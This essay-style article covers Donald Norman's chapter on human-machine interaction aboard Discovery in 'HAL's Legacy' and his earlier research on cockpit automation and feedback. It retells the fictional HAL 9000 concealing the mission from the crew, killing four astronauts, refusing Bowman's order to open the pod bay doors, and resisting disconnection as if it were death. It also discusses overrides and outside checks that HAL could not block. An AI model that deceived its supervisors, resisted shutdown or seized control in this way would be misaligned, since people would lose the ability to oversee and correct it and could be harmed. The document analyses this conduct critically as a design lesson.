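# Donald A. Norman on Human-Machine Interaction Aboard Discovery in HAL's Legacy

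## The film's spaceship and computer, and the 1997 book about them

"Living in Space: Working with the Machines of the Future" is an essay by the American cognitive scientist and designer Donald A. Norman about the crew and machines aboard Discovery, the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Discovery is carrying five astronauts and a talking computer, the HAL 9000, to Jupiter. HAL runs nearly every system on the ship and kills four of the astronauts. The essay is chapter 12 of *HAL's Legacy: 2001's Computer as Dream and Reality*, which David G. Stork edited for MIT Press.

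*Curriculum Vitae* (Norman, 2024) lists Norman as a vice president at Apple until 1997 and an executive at Hewlett-Packard from that year. He had retired in 1993 from the University of California, San Diego, where he was the founding chair of the cognitive science department. His best-known book was *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), and he had also written about automation and accidents in aircraft. He advocated human-centered design, which starts from what people can do, what they need and what they get wrong, and fits the machine to them.

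Stork, the chief scientist at Ricoh's California research center, timed the book to HAL's birthday. HAL becomes operational on January 12, 1997, in the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the screenplay, and in 1992 in the film. *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1997), the abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford on January 17, 1997, describes the exercise as a comparison of the film's computer science "predictions" with the technology of the day. It lists interface design among the topics and gives October 1996 as the book's release date. Publishers Weekly's *Dave, My Mind is Going* (1996) calls the book a nontechnical anthology and mentions a web edition with some chapters in full and others only as abstracts.

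The 1998 paperback of Stork's *HAL's Legacy* has sixteen chapters. Most cover a single ability of HAL's, such as chess, speech, vision or planning, and five use a line of HAL's as their title, more or less word for word. Norman's chapter, on pages 263 to 278, comes between one on lipreading and one on emotions. Reviewers disagreed about how closely the book was connected to the film. Yee (1997), in a review also titled *HAL's Legacy*, found the connections substantial, but the reviewer for Metroactive thought that some contributors had embarrassingly little to say about the film.

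### How the crew runs Discovery

Two of the five astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake. The other three, the survey team, have no work to do until the ship nears Jupiter and hibernate to save food and air. Their hearts beat three times a minute and their body temperature is about three degrees centigrade. HAL watches over them and handles navigation, life support and communications. It says in *2001* that its responsibilities "range over the entire operation of the ship".

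Bowman and Poole interact with HAL mostly by talking. When Poole lies down to watch a birthday message from his parents, he asks HAL to put it on the screen, then to raise his headrest a bit and later to flatten it a bit. The astronauts control much heavier machinery the same way. To work outside the ship, an astronaut rides in a pod, a small one-person craft with mechanical arms, and asks HAL to prepare it, turn it and open its doors. HAL listens everywhere and sees through camera lenses with glowing red centers in rooms throughout the ship.

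Besides all this talk, the film has panels of screens and banks of buttons, which the set designers built. Frederick Ordway, Kubrick's science adviser, insisted on knowing what every assembly was for, down to the label on each button and the data on each display. The film also includes some paper, as when HAL reports a fault and Bowman asks for hard copy.

Discovery is an extreme case of automation, in which a machine performs tasks or makes decisions that a person used to handle. People who study automation use a few terms to describe what can go wrong between operators and machines. Feedback is the information a system gives its operators about what it is doing and how well it is working. On Discovery, much of it comes through HAL's voice. Operators are out of the loop when they no longer follow what an automated system is doing and so cannot intervene effectively. Automation complacency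 is the tendency to stop checking a system that has usually been right. An override is a person's ability to stop an automated system or take control from it. A system has unchecked authority if it can act in ways that no person can inspect, question or override in time.

### The computer when it was still Athena

Three years before the film opened, the computer was named Athena and had a woman's voice. A typed note from the office of the designer Eliot Noyes uses that name and describes what the computer can do. The catalog entry, Computer History Museum's *Description of "Athena" (later HAL 9000) computer design* (1965), dates the note July 20, 1965. The note is headed "IBM Movie", and Computer History Museum's *Background document describing design concepts* mentions that Noyes was involved with IBM at the time. That document also names Clarke's script story as a source, and the note cites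 script pages. The note is best read as a designer's inventory of what the script required.

The Computer History Museum's note, *IBM Movie*, describes a different crew from the film's. Its six members each have a specialty. Bowman commands, Poole is the bio-medical officer, and the others look after propulsion, communications, navigation and life support. They work in shifts of three for the first ten days. Then everyone but Bowman goes into hibernation, leaving him alone with the computer.

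Athena's "Bio-sensor" display covers oxygen pressure, temperature, hull leaks, radiation and the crew's metabolism. The computer makes the navigational calculations, controls flight maneuvers and helps to revive the sleepers. It has transmitters, receivers and radars. It supplies movies, music, chess, word games, newspapers, manuals and engineering drawings to help a man pass the months, and it can show the faces of people on Earth on a screen. It also keeps a log of the voyage that contains both its own entries and the ones Bowman dictates.

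In the note, Bowman can give Athena orders by speaking, pressing buttons, or typing on "glorified typewriter" keyboards, and Athena replies through a speech synthesizer. The film kept the speech and the buttons but dropped the keyboards. In the note, Bowman also turns on the ship's beacon transmitter when he gets up each "morning", though the computer may operate it as well. None of the note's nine points covers switching the computer off or what happens if Bowman and Athena disagree.

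In one draft of the script, the computer, Athena, refuses to let Bowman leave the ship, citing a "Directive 15" against leaving it unattended. To go out after a drifting antenna, he has to override the computer by modifying its program, which works but is slow.

The advisers also had to settle how big the computer would be. Noyes's office drew a command post inside it, according to the catalog entry for Computer History Museum's *Design drawing of "Athena" (later HAL 9000) computer* (1965). Con Pederson of Graphic Films, a company that Kubrick had hired as a design consultant, asked around in the computer industry and gave the opposite advice. Museum of the Moving Image's *The Design of HAL 9000* quotes his 1965 message to Kubrick, which predicted that computers would shrink to "little featureless magic boxes in a decade or so". Kirkus Reviews, in its notice of Stork's book, names miniaturization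 as the big advance that Kubrick and Clarke failed to foresee, although Pederson had told Kubrick to expect it. The film used both ideas. Day to day, the crew sees HAL as a lens in a small panel, but its circuits fill a room large enough for a man to float into.

### Who could overrule whom

The novel tells several of the following scenes differently. This is how they go in the film.

HAL first appears in *2001* in a BBC program about the mission. The interviewer, Mr. Amer, calls HAL the brain and central nervous system of the ship and asks whether so much responsibility ever causes it to lack confidence. HAL answers that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information, and that they are all "foolproof and incapable of error". The case for trusting HAL is this record, which HAL itself reports. Amer then asks if it is frustrating to depend on people to carry out actions.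 HAL says it is not in the slightest, though it evidently needs human hands for some jobs. Poole says that one comes to think of HAL as another person, a sixth member of the crew. No one in the program brings up how the crew would check HAL's judgment or take over from it.

Next, Poole loses a chess game to HAL. HAL tells him that he has missed something and lists the moves to mate. Poole looks at the board for a few seconds, says "Looks like you're right", and resigns. This is the easiest check in the film, since all the evidence is on the board in front of him and the result has no consequences. Poole still misses small mistakes in the moves HAL lists.

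Part of HAL's job is to assess Bowman and Poole, who have no matching report to write on HAL. After admiring Bowman's sketches, HAL apologetically asks whether he is having second thoughts about the mission. It brings up the rumors of something dug up on the moon, the tight security, and the three scientists who came aboard already asleep. Bowman guesses that HAL is working up its crew psychology report, and HAL replies, "Of course I am."

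In the middle of this conversation HAL announces a fault in the AE-35 unit, a part of the antenna that keeps the ship in touch with Earth. HAL says that the unit still works but will fail completely within 72 hours, and that this figure is completely reliable. The people are still in charge at this point, and they handle the problem properly. Bowman decides to bring the unit in, talks to Poole and contacts Mission Control, which runs the data through its simulator and approves the plan. Bowman fetches the unit in a pod, but he and Poole can find nothing wrong with it on the test bench.

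HAL recommends putting the unit back and letting it fail so that they can trace the cause. The ship would be out of communication with Earth while the unit was replaced, which HAL considers acceptable. Mission Control agrees to the test but reports that, according to its twin 9000 computer on the ground, HAL was wrong to predict the fault. Mission Control finds this hard to believe and is running further checks. When Bowman asks HAL to explain the discrepancy, HAL attributes it to human error, which it says has always been the cause of such things. The film does not explain the false prediction. Three outside checks on HAL (the bench test, the controllers and the twin) have now worked or begun to work, but none of them can take control of the ship away from HAL.

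The two astronauts want to talk without HAL, so Bowman invents some trouble with a transmitter and they shut themselves in a pod. They test their privacy by asking HAL several times to rotate the pod. When it doesn't move, they conclude that HAL cannot hear them. Poole has a bad feeling about HAL. He says that if they put the unit back and it doesn't fail, that settles the matter, but "There isn't a single aspect of ship operations that's not under his control." The only override they can think of is disconnection, which would mean cutting HAL's higher functions, leaving the purely automatic systems running, and carrying on under a computer on the ground. Bowman points out that nobody has ever disconnected a 9000, and he is not sure what HAL would think about it. They don't know that HAL is watching their lips through the pod's window.

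Poole goes outside to put the unit back. HAL takes control of his pod and drives it at him, and he tumbles away from the ship with his air line cut. Bowman can ask only HAL what happened, and HAL says it does not have enough information. He sets out after Poole in a second pod, which HAL prepares for him, and leaves his helmet behind. While he is gone, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleeping men. HAL's authority is unchecked here because the victims are unconscious, the one man who might have stepped in is outside, and the film shows no step at which HAL needs anyone's consent. Mission Control sends no message in these scenes.

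Bowman returns with Poole's body and asks HAL to open the pod bay doors. He calls nine times over three quarters of a minute before HAL replies, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." HAL explains that the mission is too important for Bowman to jeopardize and that it knows he and Poole were planning to disconnect it. Until now, spoken commands had opened every door because HAL chose to act on them. Bowman can repeat the order but cannot enforce it, and HAL ends the conversation.

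Bowman's remaining way in is the emergency airlock, which he can work by hand. HAL says he will find this "rather difficult" without a helmet, but does not claim to be able to keep the door shut. Bowman opens the lock with the pod's mechanical arms, backs the pod up to it and fires the explosive bolts on the pod's door. The escaping air throws him across the gap into the lock, where he lets the air back in. This is the first time since the refusal that a person has overruled HAL, and Bowman does it with equipment that works without HAL's agreement.

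From there Bowman goes to the room that holds HAL's circuits and takes out the modules one at a time. HAL can now try to stop him only by talking. In *2001*, it asks what he thinks he is doing, suggests a stress pill, admits to "some very poor decisions recently", promises that its work will be back to normal, and finally says it is afraid. Bowman keeps going. HAL's speech slows, and it sings "Daisy" before it stops.

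A recording then starts to play. Heywood Floyd, the official who investigated the find on the moon, made it before the ship left Earth, for the whole crew to watch when they reached Jupiter. He explains that eighteen months earlier, people had found a black monolith under the lunar surface. It was the first evidence of intelligent life beyond Earth, and it had sent a single powerful radio signal toward Jupiter. He says that, for security reasons, only HAL knew this on board.

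## Norman's account of automation before the chapter, 1977 to 1996

Norman had been studying people who supervise machines for almost twenty years when he wrote about Discovery, starting with spacecraft. From 1977 to 1979 he served on a NASA study group on machine intelligence and robotics. The astronomer Carl Sagan chaired it, and the members included the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky and Thomas Sheridan, an MIT professor of engineering and applied psychology.

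The group wanted more automation in space. Its executive summary, NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979), criticizes the agency for lagging years behind in computing. It also warns that too many things compete for people's attention in a mission crisis, and proposes that computers work through the possible failures for them.

The full report, NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1980), has a section closer to Norman's own field. The group wrote that as computers became more capable, the operator was becoming a "manager" or "supervisor", a role that was poorly understood. They described confusion about how to feed information back to operators and how to divide tasks between people and machines. They still recommended leaving detailed control to computers and the more complex decisions to people. These were consensus findings, so they can't be attributed to Norman alone,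 but he later found many faults in how that division of labor worked in cockpits.

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A footnote on the accident in the NASA group's summary suggests using robots to turn valves in places too radioactive for people. Norman drew a different lesson after joining some social and behavioral scientists who were trying to find out why the operators had made such terrible mistakes. In *The Hidden Frustrations of Everyday Things*, he recalls hoping to use his research on error to teach people to avoid mistakes, and being surprised when the group blamed the design of the control room instead. He is blunter in *Design With Humans in Mind*, a profile from the Association for Psychological Science, where he says that the operators "had done nothing wrong" and that the equipment might as well have been built to produce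 mistakes.

From this, Norman came to the general view that when a failure seems to be "human error," the cause is usually a badly designed system. He continued his nuclear work, and lists consulting on control room operators and safety from 1981 to 1984 and serving on the board that reviewed a safety study of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire.

Both accounts of Three Mile Island are recollections from long afterward, and they clear the operators completely, which can go too far. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA on pilots and cockpit automation, Woods and Sarter (1998) argue that blaming the designer instead of the pilot is no progress. In their view, an accident has several contributing causes, none of which is enough to produce it alone. Norman's writing on aircraft is closer to this position than his remarks about the reactor are.

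### Three aircraft

By the late 1980s, NASA's Ames Research Center was funding Norman and his colleague Edwin Hutchins under a program on aviation safety and automation. The main statement of Norman's theory came out of this work. He wrote it for a Royal Society meeting in June 1989, and Oxford University Press published it the next year in a collection on hazardous situations. That version is listed as Norman (1990), in *Problem of Automation*.

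In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) first acknowledged that automation had made flying more efficient and that accident rates had fallen as it spread. But he worried that it also isolated the crew. Some of this isolation was physical, since the crew of a large plane couldn't see most of the aircraft. He thought mental isolation mattered more, and he borrowed an example from a paper mill. The operators there had once walked the floor, where they could hear, smell and feel the process. Now they sat above it in a soundproof glass room and watched meters, which gave them less information.

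He then describes three incidents. In February 1985 a China Airlines 747 was about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco when its outer right engine slowly lost power. This would have turned the plane to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then, in Norman's account, the crew had no time to find the cause and act. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, badly damaged. The autopilot worked by moving the pilots' controls, so they could in theory have noticed the problem earlier from the position of the control wheel.

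The next incident involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The captain died, and six passengers and the first officer suffered serious injuries. The first officer had seen that they were too low and had told the captain, who didn't answer. But this captain hardly ever answered, and he often flew low. He was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer, who was therefore in a poor position to insist. The first officer didn't realize that the captain was incapacitated and possibly already dead of a heart attack.

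Norman also cites a United Airlines simulator study to show that this was not an isolated event. Captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated planes hit the ground. The other crew members took 30 seconds to four minutes to recognize and correct the problem.

The last incident comes from a captain's voluntary report to NASA, dated February 1987. His plane had three engines and a crew of three, and it had just leveled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer, who looked after the fuel, told him that all three engines were drawing from tank number 2, but the level in tank number 3 was falling. The captain sent him back to the cabin to look at the wing through a window. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was cocked to the right. He had the first officer switch off the autopilot, and the plane began to roll, which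 confirmed that it was out of balance. The second officer came back and reported fuel pouring off the wing. The imbalance was already about 2,000 pounds.

The autopilot had been turning the wheel a little at a time to hold the plane level as one side grew lighter. Any of the three men could have seen it move, but none of them did until the fuel gauge made them suspicious.

Norman later took part in an informal rerun of this incident in a Boeing 727 simulator at NASA Ames. The second officer again missed the wheel, even though he had read the report on the original incident. Norman concluded that the wheel's position wasn't a very noticeable cue. One informal run can't establish much, but it counts against the idea that the original crew was unusually careless.

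### Why the autopilot hides the problem

An autopilot is a feedback loop. It compares what the plane is doing with what it should be doing and corrects any difference. Norman (1992), in *The Teddy*, a chapter of a later book, explains this with a car's cruise control, which slows the car when it goes too fast and speeds it up when it goes too slow. Such a loop conceals trouble because it holds steady the things whose change would have alerted the pilot. The correction grows as it does so, and in the fuel leak only the wheel showed this sign that something was wrong.

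To find out whether automation itself was to blame, Norman proposed a pair of thought experiments. In the first, a captain hands control to the autopilot, and in the second, to the first officer, who flies by hand. For the captain, the flying has been automated both times. If the plane keeps pulling to one side, the autopilot will correct it silently, and the crew will find out only by chance. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more" and wonder aloud why. Norman thought that with a person at the controls, the crew would almost certainly have caught both the engine failure and the fuel leak much earlier.

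His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Automatic equipment works well under normal conditions and can compensate for a developing fault.
2. While it compensates, it gives the crew little or no sign that it is working harder than usual.
3. Sooner or later a fault exceeds what the equipment can handle, and people have to take over.
4. People who haven't followed the fault as it developed often can't diagnose it in time.
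5. A captain can hand the same task to a person and stay informed, because people comment on what they are doing.

Therefore the fault lies in poor feedback and interaction, and not in the amount of automation.

The Cape Cod crash supports the conclusion by showing that a crew can lose track of a flight with no automation aboard, so automation can't be the only cause. But it also weakens the thought experiment, because the pilot who stayed silent was human, and the United study shows that other crews can be slow to react too. The comparison works only if the first officer talks and the captain listens. Norman accepts this. He says that proper callouts and responses, between two people who treated each other as equals, would have revealed the captain's condition. So a good autopilot would have to match a good crew.

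The comparison was also still a prediction. Norman wrote that he and his colleagues planned to test it in a formal experiment and to carefully replicate the fuel leak.

Norman mentions that newer airliners need a crew of two where older ones needed three, but he also doesn't consider how the smaller crew affects feedback. In the fuel leak, the third crew member spotted the problem. Automation that removes this job also removes a source of the conversation Norman valued, so the amount of automation and the quality of feedback are harder to separate than his conclusion suggests.

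### Too intelligent or not intelligent enough

Norman was answering Bainbridge's well-known argument (1983) that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. One of the "ironies" in this literature is that automatic equipment helps most when the work is light and routine, and least in an emergency. Norman agreed with the diagnosis, but he thought such failures happened because the machines were not powerful enough, while others blamed too much automation.

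Norman thought automated equipment had reached an intermediate level of intelligence, which was the worst level to stop at. It could take over work that people used to do, but it couldn't handle every abnormality or keep people informed the way a colleague would. Pilots with less automation know what is happening because they do the flying themselves, while perfect automation would leave operators with nothing to do and so no need to know. In between, the machine does the easy part, and a person has to take over the hard part without warning. Norman's remedy was to make the equipment either less intelligent or more so.

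Norman's claim that intermediate automation is "worst" makes sense only for the moments when something goes wrong. By his own account, accidents had become rarer as this automation spread, so he can't mean that it made flying more dangerous overall. And since one of his two remedies is to remove some of the automation, he disagrees with the critics of "overautomation" less than his title implies.

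Norman explained why designers kept making silent machines. A designer who has to build a control device is finished once it works. The device can work without displaying how much effort it is using, so the display looks optional. It becomes essential only when the equipment fails or something unexpected happens, and Norman thought designers should always expect such events.

He wrote that good design should assume that errors will occur, provide feedback and interact with operators continually, and allow for the worst situations. He summed this up as "a soft, compliant technology, not a rigid, formal one". He didn't define the phrase further, but judging by the rest of the paper, he meant technology that adjusts what it tells people to the problem and to how they are working, rather than doing its task silently until it reaches a limit.

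Better feedback wouldn't solve every problem Norman lists. He notes that pilots who rely on automation may lose some of their manual skill. An earlier warning would give these pilots more time but wouldn't restore their skill.

### Would more feedback overload the crew?

Norman shared the worry that pilots already have plenty to look at and listen to. He used alarms as his example of how not to inform people. Each instrument sounds a buzzer or flashes a message when something crosses a single threshold. As these alarms multiply, many of them unreliable, they become a problem themselves. He also admitted that attempts at better feedback at the time tended either to present too little or to turn into a nagging "back-seat driver".

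He replies that he is asking for a different kind of feedback. It should be continuous but unobtrusive, like the talk of people solving a problem together, and should adapt to the people and the situation. He adds, "We do not yet know how to do this with automatic devices."

Norman writes that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report that it was using more and more control, or make a fuel system report a leak. But the next emergency will involve some other system and a slightly different anomaly. To catch problems in general, the equipment would have to understand what the aircraft's control settings imply, notice when events don't fit, and bring up the discrepancy as naturally as a colleague does. So the overload objection doesn't refute Norman, but it does show that in 1989 he could describe good feedback without having a general method for building it.

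Nearly a decade later, Woods and Sarter were still working on the same problem. They cite Norman on automation that compensates silently, and describe the result as a "bumpy" transfer of control, in which the crew takes over late and unprepared. They also make the concern about overload more specific. When a flight goes wrong, the crew has more to monitor and discuss, so any extra work a machine creates comes when they are least able to handle it. A sound that plays whenever the autopilot adjusts the trim would give the crew too much information, and an alarm at a fixed threshold often comes too early or too late. They recommend feedback that escalates gradually as the automation nears its limits, and they want designers to plan all the signals together and test them on crews.

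They also separate the presence of data from what they call observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to get meaning from the data. This fits the fuel leak well, because the wheel had been giving the crew the right information all along, but in a form they were very unlikely to notice.

Woods and Sarter add that people also need to be able to direct the machine, a requirement Norman's paper barely touches. Otherwise they may see what it is doing wrong and have no remedy except to take over the whole job by hand. Norman's captains could at least do that. The captain with the fuel leak had the autopilot switched off as soon as he became suspicious, and it did not resist him as HAL resisted Bowman.

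Norman took up the question of control in his 1992 chapter. He imagined the Teddy, a talking computer that a person receives in early childhood and keeps for life as assistant, memory and confidant. Norman was happy for people and machines each to do what they do best, but he saw trouble when machines take the initiative away from people. He wasn't sure people would insist on keeping it. In one of his scenarios, Congress requires every Teddy to have an off switch to protect civil liberties. In another, Congress bans the switch after some unfortunate incidents that occur while Teddys are switched off.

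## The 1997 chapter on controls, crew and computer aboard Discovery

After Teddy, which belonged to one person for life, Norman turned to Discovery's talking computer, which runs a ship and shares it with a crew. The following description of his chapter relies on Stork's introduction to the book, not on Norman's own text. *HAL Origins*, an online compilation, reproduces the introduction along with much of Murray Campbell's chapter on chess and Ray Kurzweil's on speech recognition.

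According to Stork's introduction, Norman considers how people would fare if they spent long stretches in space working alongside computers. His idea of intelligence, in machines and in people, is much broader than the logical kind that preoccupied the field. He stresses the importance of emotion and thinks designers need to consider it along with other "softer" aspects of cognition, such as making mistakes. Stork groups Norman with Minsky and with Rosalind Picard, who wrote the next chapter, as people who argue that emotions are essential to computer cognition.

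These are two claims, and it is possible to accept one without the other. The first is that astronauts have moods and make mistakes, so a machine designed for perfectly logical operators will suit them badly. Norman had been saying much the same about pilots for years. The second is that the computer can't think well without something like emotion of its own. This claim is much stronger, and the aircraft incidents don't support it, since a fuel gauge can be designed to suit tired pilots without having emotions. Stork doesn't connect either claim to a particular scene or report what Norman would have built in place of HAL.

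*Doraemon's Gadget Lab* (2025), a paper on the inventions in a Japanese manga series, credits Norman with naming three contributions science fiction can make to design: "prediction, social sensitivity, and scenario generation". It cites the same source for a plenary panel with cyberpunk authors at a 1992 conference on human-computer interaction. Most of Stork's book is about prediction, with each contributor asking how close the technology of 1997 had come to one of HAL's abilities. Stork says Norman imagines months of daily life with the computer, which is closer to scenario generation.

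Reviewers at the time paid the chapter almost no attention. Hubbard (1997), writing for language teachers in *Review of HAL's Legacy*, mentions "human computer interaction" only in a list of chapters he hasn't discussed. Yee touches on the subject of every chapter except Stork's introduction and Norman's. Kirkus Reviews, Pham in *Dave, Stop, I'm Afraid*, and Wilson (1997) in *HAL's Legacy and Large-Scale Software Design* also omit Norman. Wilson's favorite chapters were those on chess and language.

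### Emotion and error on a long voyage

Stork finds the astronauts aboard Discovery dull and robotlike. They sleepwalk through meetings, chat about ham sandwiches and mumble when the BBC interviewer greets them, while HAL answers him with animation and interest. Stork thinks that by the middle of the film, viewers have accepted that HAL has more personality than the crew. Campbell suggests that one reason the two waking men seem listless is that they have little to do, since HAL runs virtually everything, and that chess is a way to pass the time on an eighteen-month journey.

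All this suits Norman's interest in the softer side of cognition, but HAL is already good at that side. It compliments Bowman, apologizes for prying and notices when he is upset, so social skill alone can't make HAL safe to live with. A defender of Norman could reply that HAL uses its understanding of the crew to assess and manage them, when they need help understanding HAL. That seems right, but it makes the purpose of the emotional skill the important issue, which Stork's summary doesn't cover.

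Stork's summary of Ravishankar Iyer's chapter offers a contrast on mistakes. Iyer reviews progress in fault tolerance, the ability of a system to keep working when one of its parts fails. Stork concludes from the chapter that engineers could make the hardware of a computer like HAL reliable even for a long space mission, though the techniques for software are less effective. He then wonders whether this sounds too much like the hubris of HAL and its designers, and recalls Poole's comment that talk of a computer with no errors "sounds a little like famous last words".

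Fault tolerance makes failures rarer, but considering mistakes in Norman's sense also means that designers ask what the crew will do when one happens anyway. The AE-35 episode calls for that question because, as far as Bowman and Poole can tell, HAL is in perfect working order, and yet its judgment is wrong.

### Buttons, screens and speech

Stork thinks the film has far too many buttons, especially in the pods. He traces this to a misunderstanding of software that Kubrick and Clarke shared with nearly everyone in the 1960s. Software is general-purpose, endlessly changeable and not tied to particular hardware. A mechanical button usually does one job, but a screen can show whichever controls are needed. By 1997, screens had already replaced many of the buttons in jetliners and fighters. Stork concludes that "one good computer screen" with windows and software buttons would have been enough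 for Discovery. He doesn't blame the filmmakers, who were working long before the Macintosh.

Stork's proposal is a fair prediction about cockpits but risky advice for Discovery, because if HAL runs the screen, every control on it works only as long as HAL cooperates. Bowman survives because he can work the emergency airlock by hand and fire the bolts on the pod's door. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with what Stork reports from Iyer, since it would move all the controls into software, which engineers found harder to make reliable.

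Physical controls aren't enough on their own. Poole's pod has plenty of buttons, and HAL still drives it into him. In the fuel leak that Norman described in 1989, the crew didn't notice that the large physical control wheel had turned until a fuel reading had made them suspicious. Whether a control is mechanical matters less than whether the crew notices what it shows and whether it keeps working when the computer malfunctions. A separate screen with its own processor could meet both conditions.

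The crew mostly talks to HAL. Kurzweil calls these conversations a clear example of an intuitive interface, and cites studies in which groups solved problems much faster when people could speak to each other. He is surely right about giving orders, since asking for a headrest to go up a bit is easier than finding the button.

Learning what the machine is doing is harder. *Donald Norman on the design of intelligent machines* (2007), an audience member's account of a talk in Toronto that year, reports Norman's argument that people and computers have two monologues rather than a real conversation. A conversation requires common ground, meaning shared experiences and beliefs, but a machine has different senses and makes decisions differently. Their aims can differ too, and Norman gave anti-lock brakes as an example. The driver wants to avoid a crash, while the brakes are designed only to keep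 the wheels from locking, so they briefly release when the driver wants them on.

The designer Bill Buxton objected at the talk that anti-lock brakes, like thermostats, simply work, and asked where Norman would draw the line. The objection is a good one, because people don't need common ground with a device that does one narrow job dependably. But HAL's job is very broad, and it speaks so well that the crew has good reason to assume they share common ground with it.

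### Poole's lost chess game

Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, finds evidence of this trust in about thirty seconds of film. He takes the short pause before Poole resigns to mean that Poole assumes HAL is right and doesn't work through the moves himself. Poole's flat tone suggests that he never expected to win. Campbell had watched scores of amateurs lose to computers, and he finds Poole's reaction extremely realistic.

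HAL made a mistake when it said "Queen to Bishop Three" instead of "Queen to Bishop Six". In the older chess notation HAL was using, each player counts the rows from their own side of the board. HAL was playing Black but named the square from White's side. Campbell credits a 1990 article by the grandmaster Larry Evans with catching the error. Campbell doesn't know whether Kubrick planted it as a hint or a writer got it wrong. He thinks a more attentive Poole might have learned sooner that HAL could make errors, but Poole wasn't looking for any because the possibility had never occurred to him.

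Campbell's reading is plausible, but the pause is weak evidence for it. Campbell himself guesses that Poole may play at expert level, and an expert could follow a short mating sequence in a few seconds. Such a player might also correct the name of a square in his head without noticing. Campbell confirms that the position was lost, so Poole was right to resign, and checking more carefully would only have given him an early warning about HAL.

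Campbell notes that Kubrick took the position from a real game played in Hamburg before the First World War. Earlier in that game, Black makes a move that is apparently not the best but sets a trap, since the obvious reply loses. Chess programs of the 1990s didn't normally gamble on the opponent making a mistake, because they were built on the assumption that the opponent would always find the best reply. Campbell concludes that HAL knows how well Poole plays and is exploiting his inexperience. Wilson infers that HAL must understand that its opponent has a mental state, and know something of what that state is.

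Campbell also points out that Poole could have declined HAL's queen sacrifice, though a duller checkmate would soon have followed. HAL mentions only the line Poole would most appreciate. So even here HAL chooses what to tell a man who trusts it, based on a good model of what he will and won't notice.

Automation complacency doesn't fully explain the disaster, though. The same two men check HAL's prediction about the AE-35 unit carefully because something important depends on it. They learn from the check that HAL is wrong, but not why.

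### A computer with orders to conceal

Clarke's novels give a reason for HAL's breakdown that the film leaves out. Tim Ventura summarizes it in *Arthur C. Clarke's Transcendence of Mind*, an essay on the whole series. HAL's designers built it to process and communicate information accurately, but it then received orders to hide the mission's true purpose from Bowman and Poole. In the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, HAL's creator, Dr. Chandra, concludes that these contradictory instructions caused the breakdown. Floyd's recording in the film is compatible with this explanation, but no character links the secret to HAL's false prediction.

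The following analysis of the story considers whether human-centered design would have helped with a machine like HAL. It is not Norman's view, and it leaves aside whether HAL is guilty of murder, which Dennett takes up in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*

Better feedback, the obvious remedy, mostly fails if it has to come from HAL. Unlike the autopilot in the fuel leak, HAL has several ways to alert the crew, but it is silent about the mission because it has been told to be. A better display would show the crew only what those orders allow. Even reporting that its instructions were in conflict would invite Bowman to ask what the conflict was.

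The planners could have partly avoided this by letting HAL say openly that some information about the mission was restricted. That would have kept the secret while sparing HAL some of the pretense. It would hardly have surprised Bowman, since HAL asks him about the rumors and the tight security moments before announcing the AE-35 fault. If the novels' explanation is right, this may be as close as HAL can get to telling him. Bowman takes the question for part of the psychology report, and HAL agrees. The film doesn't settle what HAL was doing, but the exchange shows why fluent speech makes withholding harder to detect. A strange gauge reading stays strange until somebody explains it, whereas HAL can accept an innocent explanation on the spot and the conversation moves on.

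Feedback from outside HAL is more useful because HAL's orders can't alter it. The bench test and the twin computer on Earth both indicate that the unit is sound. But Bowman and Poole still don't know whether HAL has made a faulty prediction or is in serious conflict with its own instructions. The film doesn't show whether the twin had been given the same secret, or whether the controllers who passed on its answer knew about HAL's orders and so might have connected the two.

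An override would have helped more, provided HAL couldn't block it. A cutoff in Poole's pod might have saved him. Life support that no computer could shut down alone would have protected the three hibernating crew members, and a handle on the outside of the pod bay would have let Bowman in. None of these safeguards requires anyone to understand what is wrong with HAL. This is a great advantage when a machine withholds information, because the crew can act on suspicion alone.

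Disconnection, the override that Bowman and Poole actually have, is a poor one, partly because it is all or nothing. Poole dies while they are still gathering evidence to justify it. Disconnection also threatens HAL, which, Ventura writes, treats it as death, and HAL starts killing after it learns of the plan. An override can therefore provoke the behavior it is meant to stop if the machine sees it coming and has time to act first. Smaller overrides would be less dangerous in this respect. Taking the pods and the sleepers' life support away from HAL, while leaving it running, would have given the crew less reason to wait and might have given HAL less to fear.

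None of this removes the contradiction, which people on Earth created by giving the computer information that they kept from Bowman and Poole, the two men who were supposed to supervise it. A designer who started from what the two men needed would have objected to this secrecy before asking about screens or switches. Telling them before launch would have spared HAL the deception, but it would have meant trusting two more people with the secret.

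## Feedback and human authority in automated systems, 1998 to 2026

The idea that a computer needs something like emotion, which Stork found in the Discovery chapter, became a main theme of Norman's work a few years later. In *Why Machines Should Fear*, Gibbs (2004) described him as a former "curmudgeonly champion" of usable design who now argued that machines would need emotions to be truly dependable.

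Norman made the case at length that year in *Emotional Design*. He treats emotion as a fast way of judging whether a situation is good or dangerous. He argues that a household robot needs something like fear to make it back away from the top of the stairs, and something like frustration to make it give up on a method that isn't working. On this view, a machine can have a useful emotion without feeling anything. That makes the claim easier to defend but less distinctive, since a simple timer can make a program abandon a stuck task. Emotion would add something only if it also worked in situations the programmer hadn't foreseen, where Norman thought the autopilots of 1989 fell short.

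The book's chapter on emotional machines opens with HAL pleading with Bowman to stop. Norman suspects that HAL's fear isn't real, because a frightened person would have fought much harder to survive. But HAL had already killed four people after learning that it might be disconnected. It matters a great deal what a dependable machine is made to fear, because a fear of stairs makes a robot safer to own and a fear of its off switch doesn't.

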